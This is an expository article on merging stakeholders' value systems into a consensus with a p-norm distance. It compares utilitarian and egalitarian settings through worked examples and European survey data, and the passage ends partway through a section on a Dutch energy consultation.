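# Choosing between utilitarian and egalitarian consensus when merging value systems

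## Value systems, consensus and the parameter that combines them

Value aggregation combines the moral outlooks of several people, groups or countries into one outlook that a single system can act on. The task arises in artificial intelligence because a system often serves many people at once, such as the residents of a town, the members of a hospital team or the citizens of a union of states. These people may all care about safety and freedom but disagree about which matters more, or about what either one requires. The system still has to choose one way to act.

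One response is to compute a compromise. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that takes each party's values as numbers and returns the single set of numbers closest to all of them. The user chooses what "closest" means by setting a parameter, p, anywhere from 1 to infinity. At p = 1, the method minimizes the total distance between the compromise and the parties. At p = infinity, it minimizes the largest distance between the compromise and any one party. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first setting utilitarian and the second egalitarian, so setting p is partly a moral choice.

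*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier framework in which designers first identify which values matter in a given setting, then estimate how each person weighs them, and only then merge the results. Errors in the earlier steps carry over into the merger, whatever p is.

### What a value system contains

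A stakeholder here is any person, group or country whose outlook enters the calculation. Lera-Leri and colleagues define a stakeholder's value system as having two parts.

One part consists of judgements. For each value and each action, the stakeholder gives one number from −1 to 1 for performing the action and another for not performing it. A positive number means that the stakeholder thinks this promotes the value, and a negative number means that they think it demotes the value. Their example is dress at a funeral. Many Western mourners think that wearing black promotes respect and that failing to wear it demotes respect, while in some Asian cultures mourners favour white. With made-up scores, one mourner might rate wearing black at 0.8 for respect and another at −0.3. Both care about respect but interpret it differently, and a system that recorded only that each of them "values respect"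 would miss the disagreement.

The other part consists of preferences between values, which run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. A stakeholder who prefers environmental protection to economic development, though not overwhelmingly, might grade that preference at 0.75. Earlier work mostly used plain rankings, which give the order of the values but not the strength of the preferences. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* that, to compare m items, each person must provide m² entries for a full table of pairwise comparisons but only m for a ranking, so ten values require a hundred numbers instead of ten.

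Value systems also depend on context. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) describe someone who usually puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A value system therefore describes a stakeholder's outlook on a particular set of options, and a consensus worked out for one set may not suit another.

### From a value system to an aligned norm

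In this literature, a norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to score how well a norm fits someone's values. Sierra and colleagues wrote it for a 2019 workshop, before the aggregation method existed. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes where the actions lead. For example, under a 20% income tax, payday raises your money by four fifths of your salary instead of the full amount.

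Each person then grades every such step, from −1 to 1, by how much they prefer the later state to the earlier one with respect to some value. Someone who values equality between men and women will prefer a state in which the two receive equal pay. The norm's degree of alignment with that value is the average grade over all the steps in all the paths that are possible once the norm is in force:

alignment = (sum of the grades of all steps on all paths) / (total number of steps)

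Suppose a norm leaves two courses of events open. One has two steps, which a person grades 0.6 and 0.2, and the other has a single step, which the same person grades −0.2. The grades add up to 0.6 over three steps, so the norm's alignment is their average, 0.2. A positive score means the norm is aligned with the value, and a negative score means it is misaligned. A realistic world has far too many courses of events to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling them at random. Their formula treats every step as equally likely and equally important, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

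The score depends on whose grades are used, so the same tax can be aligned for one citizen and misaligned for her neighbour. For a group, Sierra and colleagues say that some function must combine the members' grades, but they do not specify which one. They mention the arithmetic average as a suitable choice because it gives the same result whether one averages over people first or over values first. With other functions, the order can change the result.

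A community has to adopt a set of norms that can coexist, so scoring norms one at a time is not enough. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) starts from the principle that a set of norms is better the more preferred the values it promotes. Its running example is an airport border. One candidate norm promotes free movement by letting everybody cross freely, while the others promote safety by requiring an identity card, a passport, a security check or a customs form. Free crossing is incompatible with every one of these checks. If free movement ranks above safety, the procedure selects only the free-crossing norm, and if safety ranks first, it selects the checks instead.

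When a single value system represents a group, a norm is aligned for that group if it promotes the values of this consensus value system, according to whichever measure is in use. The content of the consensus therefore determines which norms pass. It can affect the outcome through its judgements (whether an action promotes safety at all) and through its preferences (whether safety outranks free movement). The formal definitions do not quite fit together, because Sierra and colleagues grade changes between states, Lera-Leri and colleagues grade actions, and Serramia and colleagues need only a ranking of values. The simplest bridge is to assign a norm that requires an action the consensus judgement of performing it, and a prohibition the consensus judgement of not performing it.

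### The distance function

The consensus value system is the set of numbers that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

U_p = ( Σ w_i |R_i − R_S|^p )^(1/p)

R_i is a number that stakeholder i has supplied, such as a judgement of one action or a preference between two values. R_S is the corresponding number in the consensus, which is the unknown. The bars denote the absolute difference between the two, called the "distance" throughout. The weight w_i expresses how much influence stakeholder i has. A user can give everyone the same weight or weight countries by population. The sum runs over all stakeholders and all entries in their value systems. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate the consensus separately for judgements and preferences, so that a user can pick a different p for each.

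The exponent p governs how much more a large gap counts than a small one. When one gap is twice the size of another, it counts twice as much at p = 1, four times as much at p = 2 and 1,024 times as much at p = 10. At p = 1 the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the gaps:

U_1 = Σ w_i |R_i − R_S|

As p grows without limit, the largest gap swamps all the others and the formula becomes

U_∞ = max |R_i − R_S|

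The rule that minimises U_1 is the sum-of-distances criterion, and the rule that minimises U_∞ is the worst-off criterion.

A small invented example shows how much the utilitarian and egalitarian consensus can differ. Three stakeholders with equal weights judge whether an action promotes fairness. Two rate it −0.2 and the third rates it 0.8. Two candidates for the consensus are −0.2 and 0.3.

| Candidate consensus | Gaps | Total gap (p = 1) | U_p at p = 2 | Largest gap (p = ∞) |
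|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0, 0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The sum-of-distances criterion gives −0.2, the median, which matches two people's opinions exactly but is far from the third's. The worst-off criterion gives 0.3, the midpoint of the extremes, which nobody said. Each value is the best possible answer under its criterion. Because the two values differ in sign, on the simple bridge between actions and norms, a norm that requires the action is misaligned with fairness under the first criterion and aligned with it under the second, even though the three opinions are the same.

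A designer who merges value systems by simple averaging is still choosing a value of p, perhaps without knowing that the parameter exists. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that their method returns the weighted average at p = 2. For example, *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), which builds on the same kind of preferences between states, defines a group's preference as the plain average of its members' preferences.

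The weights in the formula above lose their effect as p approaches infinity. Because w_i stands outside the power, taking the root means that a weight w acts on its stakeholder's gap as w^(1/p), which tends to 1 for any positive weight. If one country has 120 times the weight of another, its advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.6 at p = 10 and about 1.05 at p = 100, and disappears in the limit. Population therefore makes no difference under the worst-off criterion. Salas-Molina and colleagues put the weight inside the power, as w_i^p, so the weights still matter in the limit, where the quantity to minimise becomes the largest weighted gap. So two systems can both use p = infinity, and both be called Rawlsian, but differ in whether a small country's objection counts as much as a large one's.

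### How the settings acquired philosophers' names

The mathematics predates the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian". In 1973 P. L. Yu, in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, proposed choosing the decision that minimises a group's "regret", which he defined as the distance from a utopia point, the usually unattainable outcome in which every member gets the most utility they could get from any decision. In a 1976 sequel, *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, Freimer and Yu interpreted the parameter p, saying that a small p emphasises the utility of the group and that individual regrets receive more weight as p rises. They derived this from results for groups of two and constructed an example to show that such results are almost impossible to obtain for larger groups. At this stage the formula used utilities, meaning how well each person does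 by their own standards, and was applied to opinions only later.

Linares and Romero (2002), in *Aggregation of preferences in an environmental economics context*, used the same family of distances to merge opinions about electricity planning in Spain. Regulators, academics, electric utilities and environmentalists each weighted five criteria. The environmentalists gave 0.713 of their total weight to reducing radioactive waste, and no other group gave it more than 0.174. The solution with the smallest total disagreement gave waste a weight of 0.173, and the environmentalists accounted for 1.13 of the 1.63 units of disagreement, or about 69%. Without invoking any philosopher, Linares and Romero described minimising the total disagreement and minimising the largest disagreement as opposite poles, and they saw problems with both. The first can treat an outlying group very badly, and the second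 can let that one group determine the result.

Linares and Romero (2002) also measured the largest disagreement, by adding up each group's gaps over all five criteria and finding the group with the largest total. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022) instead take the largest gap on any single entry. A stakeholder who disagrees moderately with the consensus on every question could therefore be the worst-off by the first measure but not by the second.

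*The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2011) described the two extremes as a "majority principle" and respect for minority groups. *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) presented three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a p-metric distance. Bentham's principle corresponds to p = 1 and Rawls's to p = infinity. Marx's requires everyone's weighted distance to be equal, which often has no solution, so Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out. They credit the ethical interpretation of p = 1 and p = infinity to González-Pachón and Romero, and note that the study behind it covers only those two values. The values in between had no established ethical interpretation.

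Even the endpoints have no settled names. Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Parameter Selection in Dynamic Multiobjective Models in Economics and Finance*, call p = 1 the principle of "maximum efficiency". Salas-Molina and colleagues (2024) call it "maximum freedom", and Lera-Leri and colleagues call it maximum utility. Efficiency, freedom and utility differ, and a theorem about sums of absolute differences does not establish which of them the sum measures.

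Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham founded in the late eighteenth century, holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting each person's welfare equally. A larger gain to others can therefore justify a loss to one person.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they most benefit the least advantaged members of society. He meant this principle for a society's basic institutions and ranked it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He identified the least advantaged by their share of goods such as income and wealth.

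Both theories concern what people have or how well their lives go, whereas the consensus formula uses what people think. Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate their two principles with a city that must choose between a car park and a bike lane. Most residents drive, so the car park yields the most total welfare, while the bike lane helps the cyclists, who are the worst-off group. The example fairly illustrates the two philosophies, but it is about who benefits, and U_p measures gaps between judgements. A driver may well think the city should build the bike lane. Bentham's successors argue for adding up welfare, and Rawls argues for looking first to the least advantaged. Calling the two principles utilitarian and egalitarian does not establish whether either set of arguments still applies when a distance between opinions replaces a person's welfare.

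## What the two criteria compute

Whether those arguments carry over depends partly on what each criterion does to a set of opinions, which an example with five people can show. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva have equal weight, and each grades how strongly they prefer value A to value B, with 0.5 meaning indifference. Ana's grade is 0.2, Ben's and Cleo's are 0.3, Dan's is 0.4 and Eva's is 0.9, so four of the five prefer B, and Eva strongly prefers A.

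### Median, mean and midpoint

| p | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.48 | B |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.41 | B |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 0.38 | A |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.35 | A |

At p = 1, the consensus is the median of the five grades. At p = 2, it is the mean, 2.1/5 = 0.42. At p = infinity, it is 0.55, the midpoint between the lowest grade, Ana's 0.2, and the highest, Eva's 0.9. The consensus rises steadily with p and passes 0.5 at about p = 3.2. So a system with p = 3 ranks B first and a system with p = 4 ranks A first, even though the grades are the same and four of the five people prefer B.

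The crossing point depends on the opinions as well. If Eva's grade were 0.8, the midpoint would be exactly 0.5, and no setting of p would put A first. Nor does a higher p always mean a higher consensus. In a master's thesis on value aggregation, Abia Alonso (2025) uses the numbers 5, 9 and 10, whose median is 9, mean 8 and midpoint 7.5. There the consensus falls as p rises, because the outlier is at the bottom. (The thesis calls p = 2 "egalitarian" and p = infinity "fairness", so the labels vary even more than the published papers suggest.)

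Going from p = 1 to p = infinity moves the consensus 0.25 closer to Eva. It also moves it 0.25 further from each of Ana, Ben and Cleo and 0.05 further from Dan, a total of 0.80. Lera-Leri and colleagues observe the same trade-off in real data, where the average gap grows as the largest one shrinks.

### Why each result follows

Minimising U_p comes down to a balance of pulls. Abia Alonso derives the condition by setting the derivative of the distance function to zero. With weights included, it reads

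Σ w_i · |R_i − R_S|^(p−1) · sign(R_i − R_S) = 0

where the sign is +1 for a stakeholder above the consensus and −1 for one below it. In other words, each stakeholder pulls the consensus towards their own grade, with a strength equal to their weight times their gap raised to the power p − 1. The consensus settles where the upward and downward pulls cancel.

At p = 1 the power is zero, so everyone pulls equally hard, however far away they are. The balance point is therefore the median, 0.30. Moving the consensus up to 0.31 would bring it 0.01 closer to Dan and Eva but 0.01 further from Ana, Ben and Cleo, so the total distance would rise by 0.01. Moving it down to 0.29 would bring it closer to Ana but further from the other four, and the total would rise by 0.03.

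At p = 2, each person's pull on the consensus is proportional to the gap between their value and the consensus. At a consensus of 0.42, Eva pulls upwards with a strength of 0.48. The other four pull downwards with strengths of 0.22, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.02, which also add up to 0.48.

As p grows, the people furthest from the consensus increasingly outweigh everyone else. When the consensus is at 0.55, Ana's gap is 0.35 and Ben's is 0.25. Ana pulls 1.4 times as hard as Ben at p = 2, about 21 times as hard at p = 10 and more than a thousand times as hard at p = 22. In the limit, only Ana and Eva matter. The best consensus is then 0.55, because a higher value would widen Ana's gap beyond 0.35 and a lower one would do the same to Eva's. Ben, Cleo and Dan could pick any grades between 0.2 and 0.9 without changing the result.

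With p = infinity, the formula minimises the largest disagreement any member has with the consensus. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe it as minimising the disagreement of the member furthest from the majority's solution, which is not quite the same. Eva is furthest from the median, and a consensus of 0.9 would minimise her disagreement. The formula gives 0.55 instead, because Ana is then as far from the consensus as Eva, and any higher value would leave Ana further away. Who is worst-off therefore depends on where the consensus is. On a single question, unless everybody agrees, the best consensus always leaves at least two people tied for worst-off, one on each side.

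The balance condition also provides a way to compute the consensus when p has no convenient formula. Rearranging it expresses the consensus as a weighted average in which each stakeholder's weight is multiplied by their gap to the power p − 2. In the example, Eva carries 20% of the weight at p = 2 and 35% at p = 3. The gaps depend on the consensus, so a program can start from a guess, compute the weights, take the average and repeat. This is the idea behind iteratively reweighted least squares, and Lera-Leri and colleagues use a version guaranteed to converge for any p. At p = 1 and p = infinity they use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. Using a very large p in place of infinity is risky because small gaps raised to such powers come out as zero on a computer. In Abia Alonso's plots, this makes the computed consensus jump somewhere between p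 = 400 and p = 500.

### Numbers and distance

At p = 1, how far a minority is from the consensus does not affect the result. Eva could give 0.31 or 1.0 instead of 0.9 and the consensus would stay at 0.30. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, conclude that minority positions have negligible influence at this setting. The size of a minority does matter, though. If two more people with Eva's opinion joined, the median would rise to 0.4, and if four more joined, making five people with that opinion, it would rise to 0.9. With an odd number of equally weighted stakeholders, the consensus on a single pair of values follows majority rule, ranking A first exactly when most of them do.

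At p = infinity, by contrast, the consensus is the midpoint between the lowest and highest opinions, regardless of how many people hold each opinion. Adding a thousand copies of Ben lowers the mean to 0.30 but leaves the midpoint at 0.55. Adding a thousand copies of Eva instead moves both the median and the mean to about 0.90, but the midpoint is still 0.55. Ana's opinion alone then keeps the consensus 0.35 away from the opinion shared by 1,001 of the 1,005 people. A stakeholder's weight has the same effect as a number of copies, so weights also stop affecting the consensus as p goes to infinity in the published formula.

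A single newcomer can still move the result if their grade is extreme enough. If a sixth person joins with a grade of 1.0, the midpoint rises to 0.60 and the mean to 0.52. At p = 1, every value from 0.3 to 0.4 is now equally good, because an even number of people can have two different middle grades.

Exaggeration works the same way. If Eva claims 1.0 when her real opinion is 0.9, she moves the midpoint from 0.55 to 0.60, closer to her real opinion. The same claim moves the consensus by only 0.02 at p = 2 and not at all at p = 1.

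Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = infinity for decisions in which a minority needs special care. Their example is a city budget for converting stairs to ramps, which only a few residents depend on. The worst-off criterion protects extreme opinions, whoever holds them, so the recommendation works if the people who need ramps hold the most extreme opinion in the city. Suppose instead that they grade accessibility over economy at 0.8, while one enthusiast grades it at 1.0 and one opponent at 0.0. The consensus is the midpoint of the two extreme grades, 0.5, and it would stay there if the people who need ramps changed their grade to 0.7 or 0.9.

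The midpoint can also be a position nobody holds. Here it is 0.55, and the closest person, Dan, is 0.15 away. If yes-or-no answers are coded as 1 and 0, a single dissenter in a country of millions puts the consensus at 0.5, which is neither yes nor no. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, cite this kind of mismatch as a reason to abandon the single consensus. Their method sorts people into groups that can agree, based on how far each person says they are willing to move. Applied to the five stakeholders, it might well leave Eva on her own and let the other four settle near 0.3. This avoids having to choose between the median and the midpoint, but a system that has to take one action for everybody still needs a way to choose between the groups.

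### Several judgements at once

A real value system has many entries, so a criterion that favors the worst-off person needs a definition of worst-off. At p = infinity, Lera-Leri and colleagues count only the largest gap on any single entry, and the person with the largest gap may differ from one entry to the next.

Abia Alonso and colleagues write the problem differently. Their consensus is the value system V that minimises

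( Σ d(V, V_i)^p )^(1/p)

where V_i is the value system of stakeholder i and d is a distance between two whole value systems. This formula first reduces each stakeholder to one number and only then applies p. They leave d open. If d is calculated from the single gaps with the same p, the formula turns back into U_p without the weights, so the two approaches differ only when a designer picks another d, such as the plain sum of a person's gaps.

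Suppose the five stakeholders also compare two more values, C and D. The table shows their grades and their total distance, across both questions, from two candidate consensuses.

| Stakeholder | A over B | C over D | Total distance from (0.55, 0.40) | Total distance from (0.45, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
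| Dan | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Eva | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The first candidate takes the midpoint on each question and is optimal under the entry-by-entry formula. Its largest single gap is 0.35, which Ana and Eva share on the first question, while Ben and Dan are the furthest away on the second. Ben has the largest total, 0.55, because he disagrees substantially on both questions. If the designer minimises the largest total instead, the second candidate is optimal. Ben's total falls to 0.45 and Eva's rises to 0.45. The grade for A over B drops from 0.55 to 0.45, so B now ranks first. Both calculations use p = infinity and can be defended as serving the worst-off, but they rank the two values in opposite orders.

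Neither calculation has a unique answer. Any grade from 0.35 to 0.45 on the second question is equally good under the entry-by-entry formula, because the largest gap is still the 0.35 on the first. Several consensuses also tie when the designer minimises the largest total, though none of them puts A above 0.50. Leximin is one rule for breaking such ties.

One problem with summing a person's gaps is that every question counts equally. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues divide each gap by one minus the weight the person gives to the relevant value, then square the results and add them up. In their example, two friends both rate a private car at 3 out of 7 for safety. One gives safety 60% of her total weight and the other gives it 30%. If the group's rating is one point away from theirs, the first friend loses 6.25 units of utility and the second loses about 2. In the formula of Lera-Leri and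 colleagues, the two gaps count equally.

The entries of a value system also have to be consistent with each other, and medians or midpoints computed separately for each entry may not be. Abia Alonso imagines three people who divide a total weight of 1 among three values, each putting all of it on a different one. The medians are all 0, the midpoints are all 0.5, and the means are all a third, so only the means add up to 1. When the entries are shares, the program therefore has to search among sets that add up to 1, and its solution may not consist of medians or midpoints.

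Pairwise preferences can also form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three people rank three values in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and grade every preference at 0.8. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. At p = 1 the consensus grades all three of these preferences at 0.8, so the values form a cycle with none at the top. At p = 2 the grades fall to 0.6, but the cycle remains. At p = infinity the grades are all 0.5, so the cycle disappears and the consensus is indifferent among the values. A procedure that selects norms from a ranking of values therefore has no ranking to use at p = 1 or p = 2, and only a three-way tie at p = infinity.

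A designer must also decide whether the consensus should be close to people's weights for each value or to their overall verdicts on actions. Abia Alonso compares a method for each. At p = 2, both methods return the average weights. At p = 1, they never produced the same ranking of the values in random tests with ten values and three or more people.

### The statistical reading of p

A statistician could arrive at the median, the mean and the midpoint without any ethical principle. Suppose there is one correct grade for A over B, and each stakeholder reports it with some independent error. Maximum likelihood, a common way to estimate the correct grade, picks the value that makes the actual reports most probable. The estimate depends on how the errors are distributed.

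| Assumed errors | Probability of an error e is proportional to | Best estimate | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | exp(−\|e\|/s) | median | 0.30 |
| Gaussian (the bell curve) | exp(−e²/2s²) | mean | 0.42 |
| Uniform | a constant up to a limit, zero beyond it | midpoint | 0.55 |

Suppose the errors in the reports are independent, and an error e has a probability proportional to exp(−|e/s|^p), where the constant s sets the typical size of an error. The probability of all the reports together is then the product of their separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a constant minus Σ|R_i − R_S|^p / s^p. The most probable truth is therefore the value of R_S that minimises U_p with equal weights. Carl Friedrich Gauss reasoned in the opposite direction in 1809, when he arrived at the bell curve by asking which pattern of errors would make the mean the most probable value.

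If the errors are uniform and their limit is unknown, the likelihood is greatest when the limit is as small as the reports allow, which is 0.35. Only a true grade of 0.55 is compatible with that limit. If the limit is known to be 0.5, every true grade from 0.4 to 0.7 fits the reports equally well, and 0.55 is only the centre of that range.

This reading explains the odd features of the two extremes. Large errors are fairly common under the Laplace pattern, so Eva's 0.9 is probably a bad measurement, and how far off it is hardly matters. Under the uniform pattern an error beyond the limit is impossible, so Eva's report is strong evidence that the truth is not low. Ben's report then adds nothing, and neither would a thousand more like it, because Ana's and Eva's reports have already ruled out everything that his would.

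The choice of p then expresses a belief about errors, which can be mistaken like any factual belief. Defending p = infinity on these grounds would require showing that people's errors have a firm limit and that errors near the limit are as common as small ones. That seems an unlikely description of how people answer surveys. Concern for the worst-off would not help defend it, since on this reading Eva may be wrong but is not badly off.

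The reading applies only to the extent that there is a truth to estimate. Whether a lower speed limit promotes safety is partly a question of fact, and a stakeholder can get it wrong. Whether safety matters more than freedom is harder to treat as a question of fact. Eva may simply prefer A. Her 0.9 would then be an accurate report of her preference, and calling it noise would dismiss her view without correcting an error. Since the method allows a separate p for judgements and for preferences, a designer could reasonably choose the first on statistical grounds and the second on moral ones. A designer who sets p = 1 because they distrust outliers will compute the same consensus as one who does so because they sympathise with Bentham, but the two owe the stakeholders different justifications.

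## How the choice changed the consensus and the norms in two European datasets

Two datasets show how much p matters when the opinions come from real surveys. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on answers from 34 European countries. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues reused those answers and added a consultation about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The stakeholders are countries in the first dataset and individual people in the second, and this difference matters a good deal at high p.

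### Thirty-four countries and three survey questions

Lera-Leri and colleagues used data from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, to build a value system for each country. Each system has two values, "religiosity" and "permissiveness", and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce.

The preference between religiosity and permissiveness comes from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explain that answers run from 1 to 4, and anyone who chose 1 or 2 counts as religious. A country's grade for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its respondents who count as religious, which is 0.94 in Georgia and 0.22 in Czechia.

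The judgements come from two other questions, which asked respondents on a five-point scale whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and on a ten-point scale whether divorce can be justified. Lera-Leri and colleagues rescaled the answers to between −1 and 1, then gave each country one figure for its religious respondents and another for the rest. The first figure represents how much the action promotes religiosity, and the second how much it promotes permissiveness.

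These are loose stand-ins. A country where 94% of people find religion important does not necessarily prefer religiosity with a strength of 0.94. Sweden's judgement on whether adoption promotes religion is 0.44, but religious Swedes, who mostly agree that homosexual couples make good parents, need not think that adoption promotes religion. The parenting question also leaves out the law on adoption, and the 2024 paper relabels the action "parenthood". Lera-Leri and colleagues call the case a simplified example and do not claim to analyse European values. The results therefore provide evidence about the method but very little about Europe.

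### The European consensus

Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus twice, once weighting all countries equally and once weighting each by its population. In the table, "religious" and "non-religious" show which group's answers the judgement came from.

| Weights | p | Religiosity over permissiveness | Adoption, religious | Adoption, non-religious | Divorce, religious | Divorce, non-religious |
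|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 | 0.013 | 0.318 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 | 0.031 | 0.315 |
| Equal | 3 | 0.548 | −0.200 | −0.029 | 0.029 | 0.280 |
| Population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.123 | 0.503 |
| Population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.400 |
| Population | 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 | 0.080 | 0.364 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | 0.027 | 0.159 |

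With equal weights, religiosity comes first at every p. With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and barely does at p = 2, but religiosity is first by p = 3.

The 2022 paper lists the figures for all 34 countries, and calculations from that list, which appear in neither paper, explain most of the table. With equal weights, seventeen countries have preference grades below 0.5, the highest being Lithuania's at 0.48, and seventeen have grades above 0.5, the lowest being Russia's at 0.51. Because of this even split, every consensus from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same total distance, 6.14, so the reported 0.504 is one of many equally good answers. Another is 0.49, which would rank permissiveness first. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the preference for religiosity here as barely noticeable, but the sum-of-distances criterion does not determine which value ranks first.

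At p = 2 the consensus is the mean, which favours religiosity because the religious countries, with grades averaging about 0.71, are further from the middle than the other seventeen, which average 0.35. At p = infinity the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint of Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. Different pairs of countries determine the judgements. Azerbaijan and Iceland determine the one on adoption, and Sweden and either Georgia or Armenia determine the one on divorce.

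Population weights change the consensus at p = 1 because Germany, France and Britain have large populations and all lean towards permissiveness. The consensus is then a weighted median, so each entry should match some country's own figure, and to two decimals each one does. The preference matches Austria's, the religious judgement of adoption matches Switzerland's, the non-religious one matches Portugal's, and the religious judgement of divorce matches Italy's. The large countries determine where the halfway point falls, but the country at that point can be small. At p = infinity the weights have no effect, so Germany has no more influence than Iceland.

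Three of the judgements at p = infinity differ between the two papers, two of them by 0.01 or less. The third is the non-religious judgement of divorce, for which Lera-Leri and colleagues gave 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024. Both figures are correct because the worst-off criterion depends only on the largest gap between a country and the consensus. That gap is 0.775 and occurs on the non-religious judgement of adoption, where Azerbaijan stands at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70. Any figure for divorce from −0.015 to 0.325 keeps every country within 0.775 of the consensus, and so satisfies the criterion equally well. The 2024 figures are all close to the midpoint between the lowest and highest countries, which is also where the consensus ends up if p grows gradually.

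Few countries are close to any of these results. Only Hungary, Lithuania and Russia have a preference within 0.05 of the equal-weight consensus at p = 1, while five countries are that close to the midpoint. In this case, then, fewer countries are near the supposedly majoritarian consensus than the egalitarian one. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let the countries form groups instead, a moderate tolerance for disagreement produced two, one of mostly Western countries and the other of mostly Eastern ones plus Italy and Portugal. For adoption, one group agreed on judgements of −0.62 and −0.38 and the other on 0.11 and 0.32. Their paper attributes the favourable judgements to the more religious group, but the country figures suggest the opposite, so the labels look swapped. The consensus for all of Europe falls between the two groups, and p determines roughly where.

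### A norm that changes sign

Neither paper goes on to evaluate a norm, but the published figures are enough to try it. Consider a norm that permits adoption by homosexual couples. One simple way to score it is to multiply the consensus judgement under each value by the consensus preference for that value, and add the results. With population weights and p = 1 this gives

0.444 × 0.007 + 0.556 × 0.187 = 0.107

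The rule is an illustration and does not come from Lera-Leri and colleagues. It is easy to interpret for a single country if the published judgements are averages, as they appear to be. Multiplying the averages for religious respondents and for everyone else by each group's share, then adding the results, gives the average answer of all the country's respondents.

| p | Adoption, population weights | Divorce, population weights | Adoption, equal weights | Divorce, equal weights |
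|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +0.16 |
| 2 | −0.03 | +0.26 | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| 3 | −0.07 | +0.22 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| ∞ | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

With population weights, the norm permitting adoption is aligned at p = 1 and misaligned at p = 2 and above. A ban gets the opposite score because the survey had no questions about refraining from an action, so Lera-Leri and colleagues assumed that the judgement of not performing an action is the judgement of performing it with the sign reversed. A system that chose whichever norm scored higher would permit adoption at p = 1 and forbid it at p = 2, using the same survey answers. Averaging the countries is equivalent to choosing p = 2, so a designer who did this would forbid adoption without meaning to take a side.

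The score turns negative because of the change in the judgements. It is still +0.08 if the preferences move to p = infinity while the judgements stay at their p = 1 values, but it falls to −0.02 if only the judgements move, even just to p = 2. Religiosity overtaking permissiveness does not explain the change, since that happens later, between p = 2 and p = 3. The choice of p for the judgements therefore matters more here than the choice for the preferences, although the ranking of the values is the more noticeable result.

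Adoption's score would also change sign under a different scoring rule, but at a different p. If a norm counts as aligned when it promotes the top-ranked value, adoption is aligned at p = 2, where permissiveness is still narrowly ahead and its judgement is 0.059. It is not aligned at p = 3, where religiosity leads with a judgement of −0.154.

The positive score at p = 1 is also fragile, because it depends on three medians, each equal to one country's figure. If each median had fallen one country further along its list, at Hungary for the preference and at Czechia for both judgements, the score would have been 0.02 instead of 0.11.

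The norm permitting divorce is aligned in every row. At p = infinity, however, where only the worst-off criterion applies, several solutions tie, and the sign of the divorce score depends on which one the program returns. The least favourable solutions would lower it to about −0.13. The adoption norm is misaligned under all the tied solutions, with scores between −0.17 and −0.06.

The weights matter at least as much as p. At p = 1, replacing population weights with equal weights changes the adoption score by 0.28, while raising p from 1 to infinity under population weights changes it by 0.23. With equal weights, the norm is misaligned at every setting, and raising p makes its score slightly less negative. Whether a higher p favours the religious side or the permissive side depends on where the median lies relative to the midpoint.

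### The Dutch energy consultation

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation about the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice in writing. On average, participants gave the most points to the municipality taking the lead (29), followed by residents generating their own energy (22), large-scale generation in a few places (15), storage that would make the area the country's battery (13), leaving it to the market (9) and becoming a major energy supplier (5).

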